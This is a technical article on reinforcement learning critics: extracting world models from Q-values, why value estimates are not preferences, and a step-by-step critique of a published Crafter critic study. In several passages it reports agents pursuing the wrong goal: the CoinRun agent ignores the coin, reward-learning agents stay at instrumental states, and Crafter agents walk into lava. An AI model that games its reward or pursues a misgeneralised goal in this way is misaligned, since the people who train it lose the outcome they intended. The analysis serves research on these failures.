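If the environment is deterministic, the unknown is a single next state, which the reader can find by matching the Q-values to a column of *M*. One goal is enough if its row has a different entry for every state. One goal is not enough in the maze, because squares equidistant from the goal have equal entries. It would also not be enough in the three-state world if A always led to C. For goal B, landing in A and landing in C would both be worth 0, so the Q-value of 0 would match both.

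A small change to the reward removes the tie. If landing in A also gives a reward of 0.1, the entries are 0.1, 2 and 0, and only C matches. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost every reward function separates all the states in this way, so adding random noise to each state's reward works with probability 1. The usual reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, often doesn't separate them.

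Matching still works with imperfect Q-values if the errors are small compared with $\Delta$, the smallest distance between two columns. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest total error over the goals for any state and action, and each state has *m* actions, the proof guarantees the right answer when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma m)}$$

The bound printed in the theorem, $\Delta(1+\gamma m)/2$, is a misprint and is far too large. With the extra reward of 0.1, the three-state critic can be wrong by up to about 0.033.

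Random environments need more goals, because each action has a whole list of unknown probabilities.

| Environment with finitely many states | Number of goals that suffices |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
| Each action leads to at most *N* states, and the reader knows which | *N* − 1 |
| Each action leads to at most *N* states, and the reader doesn't know which | 2*N* − 1 |
| No restriction | As many as there are states |

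The first three rows hold for almost every choice of rewards. The last row also allows the common setup with one goal per state, where each goal gives reward only in its own state. More generally, the rewards must span the state space, meaning that some combination of them can produce any reward function on the states. *M* then has full rank for almost every policy and for all but a finite number of discounts. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state world with one goal per state in which the method fails at a discount of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, and works at every other discount.

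If the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal, *M* has full rank whenever the rewards span the states. Critics with one output per reward component, such as drQ, meet the same-policy condition because they evaluate every component under one policy. Each component with a known reward adds a row to the system, but a few components are rarely enough to recover the dynamics of a random environment.

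Learning Q-values for more discounts or policies doesn't replace learning them for more reward functions. Suppose an action leads to one of three dead ends that pay 0, 1 and 2 on every step forever. Chances of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 give the same average reward as chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so the Q-values are equal at every discount and under every policy. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any single reward function on four or more states, there are environments whose dynamics can't be recovered from the Q-values, even with every discount and policy.

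### What the experiments recovered

Letcher and colleagues trained agents with a variant of Q-learning, ten times per setting, and extracted a model of the environment from each agent. They tested each model by planning inside it for goals the agent had never trained on, then measuring each plan's return in the real environment.

FourRooms is a grid of four rooms with 68 open cells and four actions. In the unseen tasks, the agent had to reach a target cell while avoiding cells that end the episode with no reward.

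| Version | What an action does | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves one cell as chosen | 1 | No error in the model; optimal plans |
| Windy | Turns 90° off course half the time | 4 | Plans within about 1% of the optimal return |
| Teleporting | Moves as chosen, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Plans within about 0.1% of the optimal return |

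The single goal in the deterministic version had random noise added to its rewards, as the theory recommends. In the windy version, the method received a list of the cells each move could reach, which left 5 unknown probabilities per action instead of 68. The table above gives four goals for *N* = 5. The method did better in the teleporting version than the theory guarantees, since a guarantee would take 68 goals. Most moves there are deterministic and the solver allowed only valid probabilities, which probably excluded many wrong answers. A good return is also a lenient test of the model, because a plan can be optimal even if some of the model's probabilities are wrong.

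Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. There were four goals, each a position for the fingertip, with a reward of 1 for getting within 0.2 of it. For continuous states like these, their theorem for this kind of reward requires goals that cover the whole state space, which these four did not. The extracted model was still very accurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.00012, compared with 0.57 for the Q-values.

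A poor critic can give a good model partly because the true dynamics fit the critic up to its Bellman error, which can be small even when the values are far off. The model network's design may also have helped, since it predicts the change from the current state and starts near zero change, which is probably a good first guess for an arm that moves little in one step.

Planning for unseen goals is therefore the stronger evidence. Plans made inside the model were nearly optimal for reaching a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal, a specified pair of joint angles, and a specified pair of joint velocities. Although no training reward depended on velocity, the critic's estimates do, because an arm's speed affects how soon the fingertip reaches a position.

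They repeated the Reacher experiment with 42 network sizes and ten runs of each. The rank correlation between the agent's return and the model's error was −0.98, so the better agents almost always had the more accurate models. All the agents trained on the same four goals in the same task. Larger critics did better on both measures, but the correlation may not hold when agents differ in ways other than size.

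In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The model extracted from an agent trained on four goal positions had a normalised error of 0.0067, and planning inside it worked for goals such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. Another agent, trained on four goal velocities, gave a similar model, and the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different goals can encode similar models. It also means that the two models share most of their errors, perhaps because both came from the same networks and training procedure, so agreement between two extracted models is weak evidence that either is right.

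### Dynamics from behaviour alone

An agent's choices can reveal probabilities even without a critic. Suppose a competent agent can either take a sure reward or try to cross the icy step for a reward of 1 if it succeeds. If it switches to the crossing once the sure reward falls below 0.81, the crossing succeeds 81% of the time.

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a general result of this kind and derived algorithms that extract the dynamics from an agent's policy. According to Letcher and colleagues, the proof covers policies that are close to optimal for a varied set of goals with up to *d* steps, and requires competence on $d\,n^2 m$ of those goals, for *n* states and *m* actions. In FourRooms that is 18,496 goals for each unit of *d*, compared with 68 single-state goals for the Q-value method. The two requirements aren't directly comparable,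 because Richens and colleagues use only the policy, while P-learning also needs the values and rewards. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state, a case Letcher and colleagues' theorems don't cover.

### What the extracted model depends on

P-learning needs the exact reward the critic trained on, including any bonus or rescaling. If the reward is unknown and may depend on the action, any dynamics are consistent with the critic, as the previous section showed. Adding more goals doesn't help in that case, because each one has its own unknown reward.

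With a state-value critic, such as PPO's, the same equations give at best the probability of moving from one state to another, averaged over the policy's actions.

Letcher and colleagues prove that with at least as many goals as states, almost any table of Q-values, even an untrained one, leads to exactly one best-fitting set of transition numbers, so a unique answer isn't necessarily right. These numbers describe the environment only as well as the true dynamics fit the Q-values.

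Some errors show up in the sum of the recovered probabilities. The robot that earns 1 on every step has a value of 100 at a discount of 0.99. If the reader assumes 0.98, landing anywhere seems to be worth 1 + 0.98 × 100 = 99, so the probabilities must add up to 100/99, or about 1.01. If the reader uses 0.99 but the training code treated a 1,000-step limit as an ending, the value is about 91 and the probabilities add up to about 0.999, with the missing thousandth due to the time limit. A network that forces its probabilities to add up to 1 hides both signs, so the Bellman error that remains after fitting is also worth checking.

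The best check is to compare the model's predictions with recorded transitions, especially for actions the policy rarely takes. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested P-learning on very large environments with finitely many states. For the more common critic, trained on a single reward in a random environment, the equations don't determine most of the dynamics. An experimenter can still change one part of a situation and see whether the estimate changes, as in the tests of a critic for the game Crafter described later.

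## Why a high value is not a preference

The value V(s) is a forecast of the discounted reward that will follow from one state, and the forecast doesn't require an alternative to that state. A preference shows in a choice, which requires at least two options and someone who can take either. Someone who could have either tea or coffee and takes the tea prefers tea, at least on that occasion.

If an accurate critic estimates 0.95 in one state and 0.30 in another, more reward follows the first state, but this doesn't show that the agent wants to be there. Whether the agent would go there, given the chance, also depends on which actions it has, what penalties they carry, how often they succeed and how the actor picks among them.

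### The same choices with every value 100 higher

The robot that earns 1 on every step forever has a value of 100 at a discount of 0.99. If its designer adds 1 to every reward, its value rises to 200, but its choices stay the same, because adding a constant to every reward in an endless task shifts all values equally. Subtracting 2 instead would make the value −100, and the robot would still behave the same way.

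The sign of a value therefore has no meaning on its own, and neither does the ratio between two values. The shift turns values of 20 and 10 into 120 and 110, so the first is no longer twice the second. A negative estimate can't justify calling an agent "depressed", a label given to an agent for the game Crafter in a case described later.

Adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choice when a task can end. Suppose an agent can finish at once for a reward of 5, or stay in a loop that gives a reward of 0.04 on every step and is worth 4 at a discount of 0.99. The agent finishes. With 1 added to every reward, finishing is worth 6 and the loop is worth 104, so the agent stays. The constant rewards the agent for each step it continues, like the entropy bonuses that kept a walking robot on the ground until its time limit.

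Differences in value between states are not a reliable guide to the agent's preferences either. In the short corridor with potential shaping, the agent still walks straight into the state with the lowest value, because the reward lies just beyond it.

### High values that the agent doesn't seek

In an invented platform game, an agent standing on a certain ledge can collect coins worth 50. The only way up is a jump that succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ends the game with nothing. Walking on along the ground is worth 20. Leaving out the discount, the two actions have these values:

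$$Q(\text{jump}) = 0.1 \times 50 = 5, \qquad Q(\text{walk}) = 20$$

The ledge has the highest value in the game, but a good agent never tries to reach it. If a glitch put the agent there, the critic's estimate of 50 would be right.

Some states have high values through luck alone. A delivery robot's state might have a value of 90 in dry weather and 60 in rain, but the robot can't choose the weather. Other states have high values because they are safe. If the robot will earn 90 whichever route it takes, every route has an advantage of zero, and the value doesn't show which one it will choose.

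### Low values that it chooses every time

A chess engine in a losing position may have three legal moves, which lead to positions with values of −0.6, −0.9 and −1. It plays the first move every time it faces this choice, even though the resulting position is one of the worst it ever evaluates.

Earlier in the game, the same engine would have avoided that position because a move worth +0.2 was available. The position and its value of −0.6 are the same both times, and only the alternatives differ. A statement about what the engine prefers is therefore incomplete without the alternatives.

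### What the choices follow

Differences in Q between actions available in the same state do resemble preferences. In the platform game, Q is 15 higher for walking than for jumping, and in chess it is 0.3 higher for the best move than for the next best. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these differences, and neither does potential-based shaping.

Comparing the values of two next states gives the same answer as comparing the values of the actions only if each action is certain to reach its state and both give the same immediate reward. The jump to the ledge doesn't meet the first condition because it usually misses. With a critic that outputs only V, a reader has to add the rewards and average over the dynamics before comparing actions.

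The difference in Q between two actions is a forecast made under a given policy, reward and discount. In Poole and Mackworth's small world, for example, the SARSA critic's ranking of two actions reversed when the agent explored more.

The comparison also has to match what the actor does. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that policy-gradient methods such as PPO need values for learning but not for acting. Deleting a PPO critic after training would not change how the agent plays. The actor may also keep habits from earlier in training that the current critic rates poorly.

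SAC ties the actor to the critic more closely by training it towards probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. With a temperature $\alpha$ of 0.2, an action whose Q-value is higher by 0.2 should be about 2.7 times as likely. In any agent, you can estimate Q for each available action and check whether the actor's probabilities follow the same order. Differences in Q are a fair summary of what the agent tends to choose if the orders match, but if they don't, the actor's choices show its tendencies and the Q-values are only forecasts.

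### When the critic does the choosing

A Q-learning agent such as DQN has no separate actor. As Fox and Loewenstein put it, value-based methods derive their policy from the estimated values. Apart from exploration, the agent takes whichever action has the highest Q-value, so changing the Q-values can change its behaviour immediately. Q-learning is therefore the strongest case for calling a critic's outputs preferences. If a preference is a tendency to choose one option over another, the order of a Q-learner's estimates within a state is its order of preference.

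The absolute level of a Q-value is not evidence of a preference, because adding 100 to every Q-value in a trained DQN changes none of its choices. A difference in value between two states isn't evidence of one either, because the agent never chooses between states directly. In the platform game, a Q-learner would give the ledge a value of 50 and keep walking.

When the critic is wrong, its estimates can also match an agent's choices while misstating the returns the agent should expect. Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0.9, but the critic estimates 0.95 and 1.02. The agent takes the second action every time, although the first is worth more. Correcting the estimates will reverse the choice.

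Q-values can't show whether the agent wanted reward all along and was mistaken about how to get it, because many different rewards fit the same order of actions. Calling the choice a mistake requires knowing what the agent was trained on, and even then it takes further evidence to show that reward was its aim.

Programs that search, such as AlphaZero, fall between PPO and DQN. The search uses the critic to choose each move, but only to compare the moves that are currently legal.

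### Treating people's values as their rewards

The same confusion can arise when engineers learn a reward function from human choices. They often do this by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The standard method assumes that the answer depends on the total reward inside each clip, plus some randomness, but people may instead be judging what would happen after each clip ends.

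*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will serve her more vegetables, when a healthier ice cream might suit her better. In the paper's terms, health is then a terminal goal, wanted for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to it.

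To define the error, they measure a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. The value $V_*(s)$ is then the expected total by which future rewards exceed the best achievable average, starting from *s*. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward *r* with value if, for some positive *c*, some constant *k* and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

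The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The constants *c* and *k* are there because scaling or shifting a reward doesn't change which policies it favours. This is the earlier constant-shift argument applied to a task that never ends.

Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, which pays 0, and when it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, which costs 1. From there it can stay, or move on to the terminal goal, which pays a large reward *M* and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of

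$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns −1 per step, which Marklund and colleagues call severe misalignment.

With $\epsilon = 1/15$ and *M* = 20, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average. The table gives the average reward of both policies when an agent trains on the true reward, on the value, or on a mixture. We set the value of the common state to zero, since only differences between values matter.

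| Function used as the reward | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average per step, always moving on | Average per step, staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| Value | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.10 | 16.8 |
| 87% reward, 13% value | 0 | 1.31 | 19.85 | 1.24 | 1.31 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the 20 is one step away. An agent that receives this value as a reward can collect it on every step by staying, without ever going on to the terminal goal. In this example, a conflation of 13% is enough to make staying the better policy. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and *M* = 1,000, about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, however small the degree of conflation, a large enough *M* and a small enough $\epsilon$ make the worst policy the best one under the learned reward.

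They also show how the standard method can produce the error. In their model, people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together. The starting state's reward cancels out, so people's answers depend only on the values of the two states reached, but the method attributes the answers to those states' rewards. With unlimited data, the learned reward therefore equals $V_*$ plus a constant. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst policy whenever *M* exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$, which is only about 1.08 when $\epsilon$ is 1/15.

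With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit but some nearby low-reward states are easy to revisit. They point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to fetch a key, but its learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and it stayed there indefinitely.

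The theorems are about a simple example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. The Atari case shows the same kind of behaviour, but they don't measure a degree of conflation for it.

### Treating an advantage as a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied a related but less harmful mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They assume that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. In one of their examples, both clips last two steps with a reward of −1 per step, so both have a return of −2. The optimal clip has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4, as it would after two steps directly away from the goal. Most people would presumably prefer the optimal clip, but a model based on the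 return within each clip rates them equally.

A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its optimal advantages, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes they judge by reward, the function it learns approximates the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the exact optimal advantage still learns an optimal policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the agent maximizes its return at any discount by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, which is the optimal action.

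In the three-state example, treating the advantage as a reward is a milder mistake than treating value as a reward. Moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0, while staying there has an advantage of about −2.1 per step. An agent trained on advantages therefore moves on, because the advantage compares the actions available at the instrumental goal instead of rewarding the agent for being there. Using the advantage as a reward is also equivalent to potential shaping with the optimal value as the potential.

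Because a learned advantage has errors, the highest advantage in a state may not be exactly 0. If the advantages around some loop of actions add up to more than 0, an agent without discounting can repeat the loop forever and never finish. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will finish even when the task calls for it to continue. Preferences between clips of equal length can't correct the overall level, because adding a constant to every step leaves the comparison unchanged. That constant doesn't matter in an endless task, but when the agent can end the episode, it can determine whether the agent does so.

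Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents trained on the learned advantage as if it were a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop predicted which agent did better. The preferences were synthetic and followed the regret model, so the experiment tests the consequences of the mistake, not whether people judge by regret. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that regret fits human preferences better than reward does.

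They also found that adding zero-reward transitions after the end of an episode moves the highest advantages closer to 0. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The two papers assume nearly the same kind of human judgement. When two clips have the same length, start in the same state and involve no chance, comparing their regrets gives the same answer as comparing each clip's rewards plus the value of its last state. The results differ partly because Marklund and colleagues learn a reward that depends only on the state. Such a reward can't score leaving a state differently from staying in it, so the better action shows up as a high reward for the state it leads to.

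### Could a critic still describe wants?

Some writers on AI alignment forums argue that human preferences are much like a critic's values. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected reward roughly as a TD error does, so part of the brain seems to learn how good a situation is. When people think through a plan, they appear to judge the predicted outcome with the same system. On this view, changing that system's estimate of an outcome would change what the person pursues.

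A common objection to treating a critic's value estimates as preferences is that most people don't want to take heroin, even when they know it would produce a very strong signal in the brain's reward system. On this account, their avoidance is a learned habit of choice, stored in something more like an actor. Defenders of the critic view reply that a person who thinks ahead also predicts addiction and withdrawal, to which the critic assigns very low value, so the critic's estimates may still determine the choice.

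Both sides could be partly right, because people probably act from habit on some occasions and compare predicted outcomes on others. When they compare outcomes, the critic's estimates would influence the choice as they do in AlphaZero's search. Even then, the person's preference would depend on how taking the drug compared with refusing it, so a high estimate for the first hour after taking it would not be enough to make them prefer it.

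In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared value functions with emotions. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Asked what the machine learning counterpart of emotions would be, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing", but that there was no great analogy because value functions didn't have a prominent role in current practice.

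The story is about a man who struggled to choose between options, so it is a better analogy for a system that compares actions than for one that only rates situations. It is also a single case that Sutskever remembered reading about. He mostly describes value functions as a way to learn faster. In chess, losing a piece shows that a move was bad before the game is over, so a program can learn from it immediately. He said later in the interview that anything one can do with a value function, one can also do without it, only more slowly, which would make a critic mainly a training tool.

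Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward changes an agent during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it, so the agent may not want even the reward its critic predicts. A robot that receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise rubbish and put it away, without any tendency to seek the reward signal. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. We can't tell which the actor would choose from a critic that predicts reward accurately, because doing the task and receiving the reward go together throughout training.

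A later note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn a policy directly and don't plan with a model. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is stronger for agents that choose by comparing estimated returns, such as Q-learners. But even a Q-learner compares its network's estimates for the current situation, so if the reward changed after training, its choices would stay the same until it learned from the new reward.

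*Two notions of a goal*, another forum post, distinguishes the states an agent aims at when it acts from the measure that training uses to improve it. The two can differ, and only the first still operates after training ends. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both operate at once, which may be one reason they are easy to confuse.

Some neuroscience researchers want to remove values from models of behaviour. Fox and Loewenstein argue that switching to policy-gradient models doesn't achieve this. Even REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method without a critic network, adjusts each action's probability according to the return that followed, which is a one-sample estimate of the Q-value. It discards the estimate after the update. Value-based and policy-gradient methods therefore both use values in learning, but this doesn't make those values the agent's preferences.

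They also stress that the usual definition of value depends on assumptions that living creatures may violate, such as exponential discounting and indifference to risk. The small prize and the icy step from the first section both have a value of 0.81. An animal that dislikes risk would always prefer the certain 0.81, but a critic trained on expected return would give both the same value.

### When the actor and the critic point to different places

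If a critic's estimates showed what an agent wants, the agent should head for the states with the highest values whenever it can reach them easily. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent, trained with PPO, starts on the left, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

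When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the trained agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

On 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Reading these estimates as the agent's preferences would suggest that it wanted to reach the end wall.

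To test this, they made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would stop there or come back after passing through. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to give higher values near the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

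The critic's high estimate at the wall was a good forecast during training, because the coin was always there and the reward was one or two steps away. It was wrong in the new levels, where no reward followed. The region beyond the wall was also new to both networks, and training had not taught the actor to stop or turn round. The experiment shows that the actor and critic can diverge in unfamiliar conditions, but it gives little evidence of how often they diverge in familiar ones. It covers one game and one training algorithm.

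Langosco and colleagues add that even if the critic learned the true value function, the actor might learn to pursue something else, and checking only the critic would miss the problem.

Varying the coin's position more during training made the agent pursue the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. Neither experiment tested whether the critic's estimates also came to follow the coin.

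In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. An accurate critic for the new levels would not have predicted this tendency, since the extra keys added nothing to the expected return.

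## A published critic read step by step

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent to play a survival game, edited the critic's input and recorded how its estimates changed. They concluded that the critic had learned a model of the game. They also described its low estimates late in an episode as a kind of depression that led the agent to end its own life. The first step in checking these conclusions is to identify the policy, discount, episode endings and rewards behind the estimates.

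### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game, Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, builds tools, fights monsters and has to keep up its food, water and energy. There are 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. Each gives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode and nothing after that. The player also loses 0.1 reward for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point regained, up to a maximum health of 9.

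Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Craftax*. The agent's input is a list of 1,345 numbers for the nearby map, the inventory and the player's condition. The list doesn't include the achievements already earned, and the agent has no memory of earlier steps.

The critic comes from a PPO agent trained with a single random seed for 100 billion steps, and the analysis uses the checkpoint at 10 billion. In 10,000 new episodes recorded with this checkpoint frozen, the median length was 632 steps and the agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes. Diamonds and ripe plants were the two hardest achievements, and the agent earned nearly all the others in almost every episode.

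### What goes into the estimates

PPO's critic estimates the value of the agent's current policy, including its random choices. Here that is the policy at 10 billion steps, which was still changing. In the training logs, the agent ate a ripe plant in 20.3% of episodes at 10 billion steps and 52.8% at 100 billion. Those percentages are consistent with batches of only 59 and 36 episodes, but the gap is too large to be chance alone.

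The discount factor is 0.99, so the effective horizon is 100 steps, much shorter than a typical episode. If an agent earned 20 achievements at intervals of 15 steps, the starting state would have a value of about 5.8, not 20. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues plot, the estimate is close to zero at step 300, and the agent finds a diamond at step 610. Even if the agent were certain to find a diamond 310 steps later, that would add only 0.044 to the value. At a discount of 0.999 it would add 0.73. A late estimate near zero can therefore mean that little reward is left or that the remaining reward is far away.

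An episode ends when the player dies, enters lava or reaches 10,000 steps. EnvPool's *Craftax* documents another implementation, which its developers checked against the official code. That implementation sets the discount to zero at the time limit as well as at true endings, so the training code may also have treated the limit as a true ending. Only five of the 10,000 episodes reached the limit, so this error would hardly affect the estimates.

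The lava rule matters more. In Hafner's description, falling into lava can reduce a player's health to 0, and every health point lost lowers the reward, so falling in at full health would lower it by 0.9. In Craftax-Classic, lava ends the episode directly, and Naderi and colleagues report that it gives no negative reward.

The remaining question about the reward is whether it includes the entropy bonus, which has a coefficient of 0.01. Standard PPO leaves the bonus out of the critic's target, as the documentation of the software library DI-engine describes. Naderi and colleagues don't link to their code, so one can't confirm that they do the same, but the estimates suggest that they do. If the target included the bonus, it would add up to 2.8 over the horizon, given 17 actions. Even an actor with a fifth of the maximum entropy would add almost 0.6, whereas the estimates are close to zero.

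Naderi and colleagues don't compare the estimates with real returns, although they could easily have done a basic check with their recorded episodes. Their confidence intervals cover the variation between episodes but not between training runs.

### Editing the critic's input

In their counterfactual analysis, they copied a recorded observation, changed one feature, and gave both versions to the frozen critic, so any difference between the two estimates must come from that change. For each test, they wrote down how the game's rules imply the estimates should be ordered and counted how often the estimates followed that order.

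| Edit | Expected order | States tested | Order held | If the estimates were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the inventories from early and late in an episode | The late inventory gives the lower estimate in both observations | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |
| Remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both | Highest with both present | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Remove the iron, the stone pickaxe or both | Highest with both present | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
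| Make a ripe plant unripe | Higher when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Remove the water in view, at different levels of health and thirst | Water adds most at low health and maximum thirst | 9,473 | 82% | about 23% |
| Remove the cows in view, at different levels of health and hunger | Cows add most at low health and maximum hunger | 9,692 | 83% | about 23% |

The last column is a calculation from the number of estimates in each comparison, not a result from the experiment.

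For the inventory test, they swapped all 12 inventory entries between an observation 20% of the way through each episode and another at 80%. For the diamond test, they took the moment before the agent collected its first diamond and replaced every diamond in view with stone, removed the iron pickaxe, or did both. They left out 21 states in which the agent carried enough material to make a new pickaxe, since the critic might then predict a reward for making it.

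The water test started five steps before the agent drank, with health set to 2 or 9, the water level set to 0 or 9, and the visible water replaced with grass. At low health, in 98% of the states, water added more to the estimate when the agent was thirsty than when it wasn't. Health had a less consistent effect. For a thirsty agent, water added more at health 2 than at health 9 in 86% of the states, and the corresponding figure for cows was 84%.

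### What the orderings show about the rules

Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so a critic that had learned this rule should raise its estimate for the combination of the two. The expected order doesn't quite test for this, and both invented critics in the table below match that order.

| In the observation | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
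| Diamond only | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Critic A adds 0.1 for a pickaxe and 0.5 for a diamond, whether or not the other is there. Only Critic B reflects the rule. A better test would compare the pickaxe's effect with and without a diamond in view. For Critic A, the effect is 0.1 in both cases, while for Critic B it is +0.9 with a diamond and −0.1 without one. The real critic is probably more like B, because later inventories usually lower its estimates in the swap test, but Naderi and colleagues don't report the pickaxe comparison.

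A failed ordering is also hard to interpret. Removing the stone pickaxe should lower the estimate because iron becomes impossible to collect, but it also raises the estimate because the observation looks like one from earlier in the game. This may be why the iron test did worse than the diamond test. Naderi and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary stone, where the estimate is typically lower with the necessary wood pickaxe than without it.

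The orderings don't measure how accurate the estimates are either. Making the plant unripe lowered the estimate by 0.652 on average, while eating the ripe one gives a reward of 1. Part of the gap may be the chance that the unripe plant ripens later. An unripe plant that the agent was certain to eat about 105 steps from now would be worth 0.35, which is about the whole gap. The critic also has no information about whether the agent has already eaten a plant in this episode, in which case eating another would earn no achievement. Or the estimate may be wrong.

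The tests support the claim that the critic responds to combinations of features that matter for reward under this policy, but they don't show that it has learned the game's dynamics. A high estimate beside a diamond doesn't show which action collects it, or what would happen after a different action. A network can learn that having a pickaxe with a diamond in view usually comes before a reward, without representing how one state leads to another. Recovering transition probabilities, as P-learning does, takes Q-values for many reward functions, but this critic has one output for one reward.

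The choice of states narrows the conclusion further. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the diamond test covers diamonds the agent is about to collect, not distant ones it might reach, and that stone isn't a neutral replacement because the agent can mine it.

### Why the agent walks into lava

Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended in lava. The share was 78.0% for episodes with a diamond and 64.2% for those without. Of the states just before the agent entered the lava, 71.84% had a negative estimate, and the agent had full health in 57.2%. In 99.2%, food, water or energy was at 2 or below, so the agent was close to losing health. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed states" and compare the agent with people who have lost their sense of meaning.

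The reward, the discount and the lava rule explain the behaviour without a mood. Once the agent has earned every achievement, only changes in health bring reward. At full health, it can't regain a point without losing one first. A point lost now and regained 20 steps later is worth

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} \approx -0.018$$

Entering lava is worth exactly 0, so it is the slightly better choice. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent whose reward after death is 0. The agent avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and seeks it if they are all negative.

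Many of the agents that entered lava had not yet found a diamond, so they gave up a possible reward of 1. The discount can explain this too. If an agent has a 35% chance of a diamond 310 steps from now, that chance is worth 0.35 × 0.044, or about 0.0155. Losing and regaining one health point lowers the discounted return by more than that, 0.0182.

The next table shows this rough example for four versions of the game. It leaves out other health changes. In the version with a death penalty, an agent that keeps playing is assumed to die 500 steps later.

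| Version | Value of continuing | Value of entering lava |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | −0.003 | 0 |
| Discount of 0.999 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Lava takes all nine health points, as in Hafner's rules | −0.003 | −0.9 |
| Penalty of 2 for any death | −0.016 | −2 |

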